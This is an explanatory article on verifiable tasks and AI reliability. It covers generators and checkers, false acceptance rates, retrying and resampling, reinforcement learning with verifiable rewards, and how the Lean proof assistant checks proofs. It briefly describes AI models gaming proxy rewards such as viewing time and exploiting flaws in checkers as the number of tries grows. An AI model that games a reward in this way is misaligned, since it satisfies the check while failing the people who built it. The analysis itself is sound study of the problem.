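# Verifiable domains and reliable AI automation: proof checking, drug discovery and where AI is deployed

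## What does it mean for a task to be verifiable?

A task is verifiable to the degree that someone can check its result objectively, quickly, cheaply and accurately. A finished sudoku is highly verifiable because anyone can confirm in a minute or two that it breaks no rule. Advice on what to eat for the next thirty years is hardly verifiable. In 2025, several AI researchers used the idea to explain why AI models had become so good at mathematics and programming but lagged at other work. Economists have since used it to explain which work people hand to AI first.

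Checking matters because generative AI models, the systems that write text, code or proofs on request, make mistakes that look much like correct answers. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a medicine 98 times in 100. A hospital cannot let it set doses unsupervised, because nobody knows in advance which two answers are wrong. A better model would help, and so would a separate check that catches the wrong answers. If that check is good enough, the hospital can rely on it instead of having to trust the model.

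### Generators, verifiers and two kinds of error

The *generator* is the AI model that proposes an answer, proof, program or molecule. A *verifier*, or checker, is anything that accepts or rejects the generator's proposals, such as a program, an experiment or a person. It checks them against a *specification*, the exact statement of what a result must satisfy. A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong results it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of right results it rejects.

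The specification for a sudoku fits in one sentence: every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the printed clues are unchanged. A program can check the clues and all 27 rows, columns and boxes almost instantly. Unless it has a bug, it never accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one.

Software usually gets a weaker check, the unit test, which is a short program that runs code on a few chosen inputs and compares the output with what the programmer expected. Suppose a generator writes code to sort a list of customers by age. The code sorts all three of the test's lists correctly and passes, but later crashes on an empty list, which the test didn't include. The pass was a false acceptance. A test can also reject correct code, for example by expecting two customers who are both 40 to be in alphabetical order when the programmer never asked for that.

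A drug trial is also a verifier. The specification is roughly that the drug helps patients with a given disease more than a placebo does. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they give the drug to one randomly chosen group and the placebo to another, and compare the outcomes. The treated group may do better by luck even if the drug is worthless, and a trial with too few patients may miss a real benefit. The feedback delay, the time between producing a result and learning whether it was right, is years long.

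Someone has to supply the specification, however good the verifier is. In *Verifiability is the Limit*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2025) argued that people can hand the writing of code to a model but not all of the checking, because if the model also writes the tests, a person still has to confirm that the tests match what they wanted. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point with a formula. For novel work that no machine can check, human effort grows as (*ν* + *c*)*E*, where *E* is the size of the task, *ν* is its novelty and *c* is the human effort needed to check each unit of output. A perfect automatic checker reduces *c* to zero, which leaves *νE*, the effort of working out what to ask for.

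Some tasks have no single specification of a good answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that when people irreducibly disagree about which answers are good, no checker with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate. For example, if one reader accepts a poem and another rejects it, any fixed verdict contradicts one of them.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's three properties

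The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the idea its best-known form in July 2025. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth).
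2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely (low noise).
5. The check can rank many solutions by quality, where a bare pass or fail would not.

The mechanism behind the law is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Fast checks that run in parallel allow more adjustments, and when the scores have little noise, more of those adjustments improve the model. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests candidate solutions over many rounds. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. This problem meets all five conditions, since a program can measure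 any candidate packing immediately and even a slightly smaller outer hexagon counts as progress.

People can make a task more verifiable by preparing the check in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem, and a broad set of test cases lets people judge a program without reading it line by line. In a longer version of the post, Wei extends the law to physical work, such as finding a better catalyst or a faster car body, if someone builds a system to measure the results quickly and at scale.

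Wei's evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. It is mainly that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers have set it, and that nearly all of those benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have been unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability.

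Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In the 1980s, he argues, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Programmers can now state an objective and train a neural network to meet it, so he thinks the best predictor is now whether a machine can score the result, because an AI can then practise. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). A month later, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as that year's major new stage in building language models.

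Karpathy's first property, that a task can be reset for another attempt, is not on Wei's list. A board can judge how a company's reorganization turned out, for example, but it cannot return the company to its earlier state and try again. Unlike Wei's list, Karpathy's three properties don't require the reward to match what anyone wants. His examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, along with mathematics and code.

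### Easier to train on, safer to use

Writers on verifiability often conflate two claims. The training claim, which is the subject of Wei's law, is that AI learns verifiable tasks more easily. The deployment claim is that people can use AI more safely on verifiable tasks, because a check catches errors however the model came to make them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use only the deployment claim to explain why AI first spread in chat, images and short bursts of code, because people could verify those outputs in seconds. Karpathy moves within a few lines from the training claim, about tasks that training can optimize, to the deployment claim, about jobs that are ripe for automation.

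A sudoku solution can be checked both during training and when the model is in use, which may be why the difference is easy to miss. In competition mathematics, the developer has an answer key during training, so the check is instant and exact. When an engineer later gives the trained model a new problem, it returns a number, but there is no key to check it against. Training may well have made the model more accurate, but it has not given the engineer a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

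Viewing time is a worse case because it doesn't measure whether a video was accurate or whether the viewer was glad to have seen it. A video platform can count minutes watched for millions of people at once, which gives a recommendation model an abundant signal to train on. Training on such a measure encourages proxy gaming, which means satisfying the check without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure.

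Factoring, by contrast, shows that a task can be poor material for practice even when its checked outputs are entirely safe to accept. To check a claimed list of prime factors, one multiplies them together and compares the product with the original number. If the factors are known to be prime, the check is perfect. Yet Keles (2025), in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, points out that a failed guess carries no information about how wrong it was. A model can learn from the differences between two games of chess or two versions of a program, but not from those between two wrong factorizations of a large number. Keles offers this as a refutation of the view that AI will solve anything perfectly verifiable, though a model might still find a better factoring method by some other route. The objection is weaker against Wei, whose fifth condition already requires a graded check.

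In September 2026, a researcher named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on X and claimed that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, is the product of two large primes. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* questioned whether Lu had really used only pencil and paper. His method hardly matters for checking the result, since anyone with a computer can do the division.

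Illustration, a more everyday example, fails Wei's first condition because people disagree about what makes a good picture. But the person who asked for the picture can see at a glance whether it suits their purpose, and theirs is the only opinion that matters for that use.

The two claims require different things from a checker. Someone deciding whether to use a single result needs a checker that rarely accepts wrong results, and can often wait a day for the verdict. A developer training a model needs thousands of verdicts but can tolerate some random error, which tends to average out over many attempts. Systematic error is bad for both, and it can get worse during training because the model learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

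### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about verifiable tasks rests on the idea that checking a result takes less work than producing it, which is often true. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls AI models needed to answer hard research questions with the number they needed to check a proposed answer. Checking took fewer calls for most of the tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used language models as the checkers and found that they helped more on sudoku, 3SAT (a kind of logic puzzle) and two sets of mathematics problems than on the other tasks in the study.

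Sudoku and 3SAT belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. If they are right, finding a solution can be much harder than checking one when checking is easy. People sometimes cite this belief as proof that checking is easier in general, but it doesn't show that, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

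Outside that class, checking an answer can take longer than producing it, as Wei acknowledges. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

John Wentworth takes the objection much further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He disagrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who on Wentworth's account expects people to delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI itself. That plan needs people who can tell good work from bad. Wentworth considers household goods such as a keyboard, a refrigerator and a pair of flip-flops, and bets that most have flaws that their owners have never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Makers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers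 don't notice. The discussion under the essay adds harder cases. A client who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor could in principle verify it formally, but specifying exactly what the code should do may be as much work as writing it. A reader of a single biology paper can look for signs of fraud or bad statistics and still be unable to tell whether the finding is true.

The clearest version of the objection comes from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm can do it for every program.

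The usual reply is that nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. A customer can demand a program that obviously halts, or one that comes with a proof, and reject anything too obscure to follow. The customer then rejects many good programs in order to accept few bad ones. This is often a good tradeoff, and proof assistants such as Lean depend on it. The reply is weaker where a bad result can look clear. Someone can show that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but showing that it has none means ruling out a hole for every possible input, and an author who wants to hide one needs only a single place to put it.

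The two sides of this dispute are partly arguing about different claims. Christiano's supporters can grant that the refrigerator has hidden flaws and still point out that noticing them is easier than building a better refrigerator. That seems right, and it supports the claim that checking is *easier* than producing. But someone who wants to rely on AI needs checking to be easy enough in absolute terms, and Wentworth argues more convincingly that for a great many ordinary goods and services it is not. The examples mostly involve buyers who could not have written down what they wanted, or who lack the information to test it, so they don't apply to sudoku, factoring or formal proof.

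People can rely on an AI model that is often wrong if they can state exactly what a right result is and an easy check lets very few wrong results through. AI should take over work first where both conditions hold.

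## How does a checker make an unreliable model reliable?

A checker can turn a generator that is usually wrong into a system that is almost always right, but only if it accepts very few wrong answers. How few depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a generator is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker accepts all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers are right, even though the checker rejects 99% of the wrong ones.

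### The acceptance formula

Let *p* be the chance that the generator's answer is right, *a* the checker's false acceptance rate and *b* its false rejection rate. An answer is right and accepted with probability *p*(1 − *b*). It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

With *p* = 1% and *b* = 0, the formula gives these values:

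| False acceptance rate | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Average tries until the checker accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 |

The lax checker finishes sooner only because half of what it accepts is wrong. A formal verifier such as Lean comes close to the checker in the last row, leaving aside bugs in the verifier and errors in the statement it checks.

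The same result is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are *p* to 1 − *p*, and an acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *b*)/*a*. If a generator is right 1% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 99. Raising them to 99 to 1 takes a factor of 9,801, which requires a false acceptance rate of about one in ten thousand. A generator that is right half the time needs a factor of only 99, so a false acceptance rate of one in a hundred is enough.

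False rejections mostly slow the search. If *a* is zero and the checker rejects half of all right answers, an accepted answer is still certain to be right, but the search takes 200 tries on average instead of 100.

Some runs need many more tries than the average. With *p* = 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 tries is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a right answer when the number of tries *N* is fixed and someone picks at random among the accepted answers. That chance is the acceptance formula multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that a single try gets accepted. At a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, it is 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 500. More tries cannot raise it above the value given by the acceptance formula, which is 99% in this case.

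The value of *a* depends on both the checker and the model whose errors it has to catch. Iyengar looked at HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises whose basic tests miss many bugs. Those tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of the wrong programs by the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model makes subtler mistakes, but it also makes fewer, so its accepted programs can still be right more often. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, their accepted programs would be right 88% and 97% of the time, respectively. A checker's error rates therefore need to be measured again when the model changes.

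### Checking each step of a long task

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent. If one wrong step spoils the result, even a fairly accurate model will usually fail at a task this long.

If a perfect checker tests every step and the generator repeats any step that fails, the whole task always succeeds and takes about 101 step attempts on average. Even a mediocre checker helps a great deal, because the generator already gets each step right 99% of the time. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong steps raises the success rate of the whole task from 37% to 90%, and one that accepts 1% of them raises it to 99%.

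Checking only the finished result takes more steps than checking each step along the way. For a hundred-step task the difference is tolerable, since a perfect final check requires fewer than three complete runs on average. For a thousand-step task it requires about 23,000 runs, or 23 million steps, whereas checking each step requires only about 1,010 steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. The method's main condition is that the model's samples are likely to include a right step and that no wrong step is more likely. When that holds, the most common answer among enough samples is the right one, so agreement among samples can replace an outside checker. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* adds that people can often check the parts of a problem more strictly than the whole, and suggests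 that an AI agent could devise checks for the parts as it works.

None of this helps when *p* is zero. A perfect checker then rejects every answer, so retrying never ends, and any answer that an imperfect checker accepts is wrong.

Errors that repeat are a more common problem. In Iyengar's example, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in a sample of MATH competition problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding another model helps less than one might hope, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B would have added 5 percentage points if the two models' failures were independent, but it added 1.6. Among 500 real software issues that 175 AI systems attempted, there were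 26 that no system resolved.

Step-by-step checking also needs steps that someone can check. A sales forecast may rest on a hundred judgement calls about customers and competitors, and nobody can tell whether a particular call was right until the sales figures arrive. Even then, a bad forecast doesn't show which call was mistaken. The chance of getting all hundred right therefore stays at 37% or lower.

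### Ten thousand tries

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems models solve when they simply retry. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from several open models, on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs in Lean and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, they allowed 250 tries. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one try solved.

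Coverage rose steadily with the number of tries. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one try and 56% with 250, while the best single-try system at the time resolved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests. Retrying could also save money. Five tries with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for about $11 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51.

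In the one complete failure, eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues guess that the models were trained on too little code. On MATH, however, the share of problems solved by one of the smallest Pythia models rose from 0.27% to 57%.

Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Lean can do that for the proofs, and test suites can do it, less well, for the code. The ordinary mathematics problems had no such checker, so Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote and a reward model, which is a neural network trained to score answers. As the number of tries per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 tries, the model produced a right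 answer to nearly every problem, but the best method failed to select one for more than half of them.

The software tests were also flawed. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave different results on the same code from one run to the next. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the data set lists as correct. The headline figure of 56% counts all code that passed the tests, so it includes any wrong code they missed.

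### Why more tries can make things worse

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry HumanEval exercises until a program passed the basic tests, then ran the passing programs on a much larger hidden test suite to measure how many were wrong. Passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For many weak models, these failures were so common that even unlimited retries could not match a single try by GPT-4o.

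They then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up earned nothing. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Later tries are worse than earlier ones, even though the model has no memory of having failed, because after several tries the easy tasks have already passed and the hard ones remain. On these hard tasks, the generator has many more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

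Stroebl and colleagues supply a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of its attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of its attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following:

| Try | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that a program accepted on this try is right |
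|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

By the third try, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a right one, it is best to stop after two tries.

In this model, each extra try adds some right programs, but from the third try on it adds more wrong programs than right ones. Whether the extra tries are a net loss depends on how much damage a wrong program does. A company that deploys one with a security hole may lose far more than it gained from a right one.

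Another risk of choosing the highest-scoring answer is that the checker may be inaccurate at the very top of its scores, where the chosen answer comes from as the number of tries grows. If answers get those scores by exploiting a flaw in the checker, more tries will find more of them.

### Weak and learned verifiers

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of choosing the best of many answers assume an accurate verifier. Most real tasks don't have one. One remedy is to merge the scores of several weak verifiers into a single score, as the Weaver system does in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025).

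Iyengar later compared Weaver's combined score with the verdicts of AI judges, which are language models that mark answers. On 500 competition problems from MATH, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of tries, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's top choice was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a randomly chosen judge.

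Asking more judges was no more dependable. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most voters make, and going from one vote to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On the science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine votes raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

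A checker can even lower the success rate when the model gets only one try. Iyengar describes an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues without a checker. When a learned checker filtered its single attempt at each issue, it delivered correct fixes for 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other attempts to replace them. Withheld fixes count as failures here, so a firm that would rather have no fix than a bad one might still choose the filter.

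These results give no general rule for how many tries to make or how strictly to check, and Iyengar found that every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Plans based on a small labelled trial, which measured the generator and checker together on a few dozen answers per task, came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Moving attempts from tasks the model rarely solves to tasks it can solve saves tries, and it also saves computing, since models in *Give Up to Get More* (2026) produced longer outputs on tasks with low success rates.

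### Training with a checker

So far the generator has stayed the same and the checker has filtered its answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the checker's verdicts to change the generator. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used to train a well-known reasoning model. For each training problem, it works like this:

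1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and usually divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the answers with positive values become more likely and those with negative values less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

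Older methods trained another neural network to estimate how well the model would do on each problem. The newer method uses the group's mean as the estimate, which takes far fewer computing resources. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the newer method often needs far more answers per problem than older ones, since an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group.

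If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens to 92% of groups of eight when *p* is 1%. When *p* is zero, the model never learns from the problem, just as retrying never solves it.

Rejection fine-tuning, a common alternative to comparing answers within a group, keeps only the right answers and trains the model to imitate them in full. If a right answer contains a useless or invalid step that happened to do no harm, the model learns that step too. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that the group method strengthens a pattern only if it is more common in the group's successes than in its failures. A bad step that is more common in the failures therefore becomes rarer, even if it also appears in some successes.

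### New ability or more dependable ability?

Researchers disagree about what this training adds. Some think it only *sharpens* the model, so that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Others think it can also teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If training only sharpens existing abilities, the trained model should do better with one try, and the base model (the model before training) should catch up when both get many tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines new ability strictly, as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of tries. Taken literally, almost nothing could meet that definition, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny chance, so in practice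 the argument is about what a base model can do in hundreds or thousands of tries.

The distinction matters less to a user who gets one answer and cannot test it. That user gains a great deal if *p* rises from 20% to 60%, whether or not the base model would have found the answer in 256 tries. The distinction matters more to the question of whether training against checkers can let AI solve problems that today's models cannot.

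Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. Training seemed to have made the models more accurate on a single try but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

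*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that base models may reach right answers by bad reasoning or luck. When it counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models beat the base models at every number of tries. The objection is fair in mathematics, where an answer may be a single number. But Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on one benchmark, and they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 hard questions. Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the effect, at least on problems of that kind.

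Later work supports the idea of a trade-off. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that standard training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how a model spreads its effort over specialized strategies, that any update that raises average single-try success must lower success on some problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who matched the trained models' performance by using a better method to sample from the base model, without training it further.

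The evidence for the crossover is weaker than the graphs suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically significant crossover, and it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. Part of the problem is that base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit on answer length cuts off more of their answers and counts them as wrong. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with a generous limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters crossed below their base model, but two with 7 billion did not. In separate training runs on a small model, the trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and stayed behind up to 4,096.

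Chen Yang also found that training improves results on most hard problems. The losses come from 2% to 3% of the problems, on which the trained model repeats the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. This is the repeating error described earlier, but here training has built it into the generator, and retrying will not fix it.

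*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) examined the sources of the single-try gains by comparing twenty released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Where the starting model often ran out of space, most of the change was in how often the model finished its answer. Where it had enough space, the gain came from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points.

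The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is strongest where researchers control the base model's training. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned shortcuts that combined several rewriting steps, which the researchers could verify because the rules are fully known. They got a similar result with an ordinary language model that simplified logic circuits. However, the base model could already do the single steps, and it failed because of the output limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the problems step by step.

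*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large gain on a more practical task, writing exact specifications for programs. With 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the model it was trained from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

Some other claims of new ability rest on too few tries. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information and found that the agent's best result in two tries beat the base model's best in sixteen. *PRISM* (2026) reported that a model's success rate rose during training on programming problems it had previously failed in all sixteen tries. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. The crossovers that Chen Yang confirmed appear between about 10 and 200 tries, so sixteen tries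 are too few to rule one out.

The two sets of papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Sharpening shows up most clearly in competition mathematics, where the base models had already seen a lot of similar material. The best evidence for new ability comes from unfamiliar tasks on which the base model was weak but had the component skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model reliable on sub-tasks it could already sometimes solve, so it can chain them into solutions it would almost never have produced before. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds 0.6% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the chain's success rate to 60%. Whether to call that a new ability is partly a matter of taste. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the largest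 models, which are trained for far longer.

A model that never succeeds needs more than a checker. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates ability only in combination with search, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's answers widened the range of problems it could solve. Hints may not be enough. Shan Yang tried five ways of giving a small model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved, and none clearly beat plain training when the model was tested on new problems.

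## How does Lean check a proof, and what has AI proved with it?

Proof assistants come closer than any other checkers to a false acceptance rate of zero. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013. It is now the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions to which more than 700 people have contributed. Anyone can cite a theorem in Mathlib without proving it again.

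### A proof as a value of the right type

Lean requires every step of a proof, including the obvious ones that proofs written for people skip. It checks the steps by treating each statement as a *type*. In most programming languages, a type is a category of values, such as whole numbers or text. The value 7 is a whole number and "seven" is text, so a compiler rejects a program that tries to divide "seven" by two. In Lean, the statement "14 is even" is also a type, and its values are the proofs that 14 is even. A false statement is a type with no values. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a value has the right type, which compilers have done for decades.

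"14 is even" means that 14 = 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*, so a proof of it is a pair: the number 7, and a proof that 14 = 2 × 7. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
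  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

1. The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, *a* and *b*.
2. The second line gives the assumptions. `ha` is a proof that *a* is twice some number, and `hb` is a proof of the same for *b*. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".
3. The third line states the conclusion, that *a* + *b* is twice some number. The word `by` announces that instructions for building the proof will follow.
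4. The fourth line unpacks `ha` into a number *k* and the fact `hk` that *a* = 2*k*.
5. The fifth line does the same for *b*, which gives *m* and the fact `hm` that *b* = 2*m*.
6. The last line supplies the required pair. The number is *k* + *m*. To prove that it works, Lean replaces *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, then uses a library theorem to expand 2(*k* + *m*) into 2*k* + 2*m*. Both sides of the equation are now identical, which completes the proof.

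The instructions in the last three lines are *tactics*. Lean runs them to build a *term*, a single expression that is the actual proof. Here the term is a function that takes *a*, *b* and the two assumptions and returns the pair. Lean passes the term to its *kernel*, the small part of the program that checks every proof. The kernel works out the term's type using a fixed set of rules and checks whether it matches the theorem's statement.

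### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

The kernel examines only the finished term, so it applies the same check even if a tactic has a bug or a language model guessed the proof. Suppose a model writes `k * m` instead of `k + m` in the last line above. The proof would then require 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*km*, which is false when *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, so no choice of tactics can produce a term that proves it.

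An author could still cheat by assuming the thing to be proved. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, or use `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. But one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any use of `sorry` appears on the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows merging related objects into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

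The kernel itself is still a possible source of error. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models found several bugs in it in 2026, and Lean's developers recommend also running important proofs through several independently written checkers.

This strictness gives Lean a very high false rejection rate. Lean cannot accept even a sound proof from a journal until someone has rewritten it in Lean's language with every step included. That work used to be so slow that few mathematicians attempted it, but *autoformalization*, in which an AI model does the translation, has removed most of the delay.

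### The working loop of an AI prover

Most AI provers repeat the same few steps:

1. State the theorem in Lean.
2. Propose a proof, or a lemma, which is a smaller theorem that the proof will use.
3. Compile the code.
4. Read the error messages and revise.
5. If the revisions stop helping, split the problem into subgoals and start again on each.

Lean's error messages make this much more efficient than guessing. When a proof fails, Lean marks the failing step, lists the facts available at that point and prints the remaining goal. For the mistaken `k * m`, the message includes the goal `2 * k + 2 * m = 2 * (k * m)`, where the stray multiplication is easy to see.

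A prover can also state three lemmas, put the placeholder `sorry` where their proofs would go, and have Lean check that the main theorem follows from them. If it does, several agents can work on separate lemmas at the same time. Anthropic has observed its model Claude using partial Lean proofs this way during original research, to test a hypothesis before building on it.

However, an error message doesn't show whether the remaining goal is true. A prover that proposes a false lemma can revise and recompile for days with no chance of proving it.

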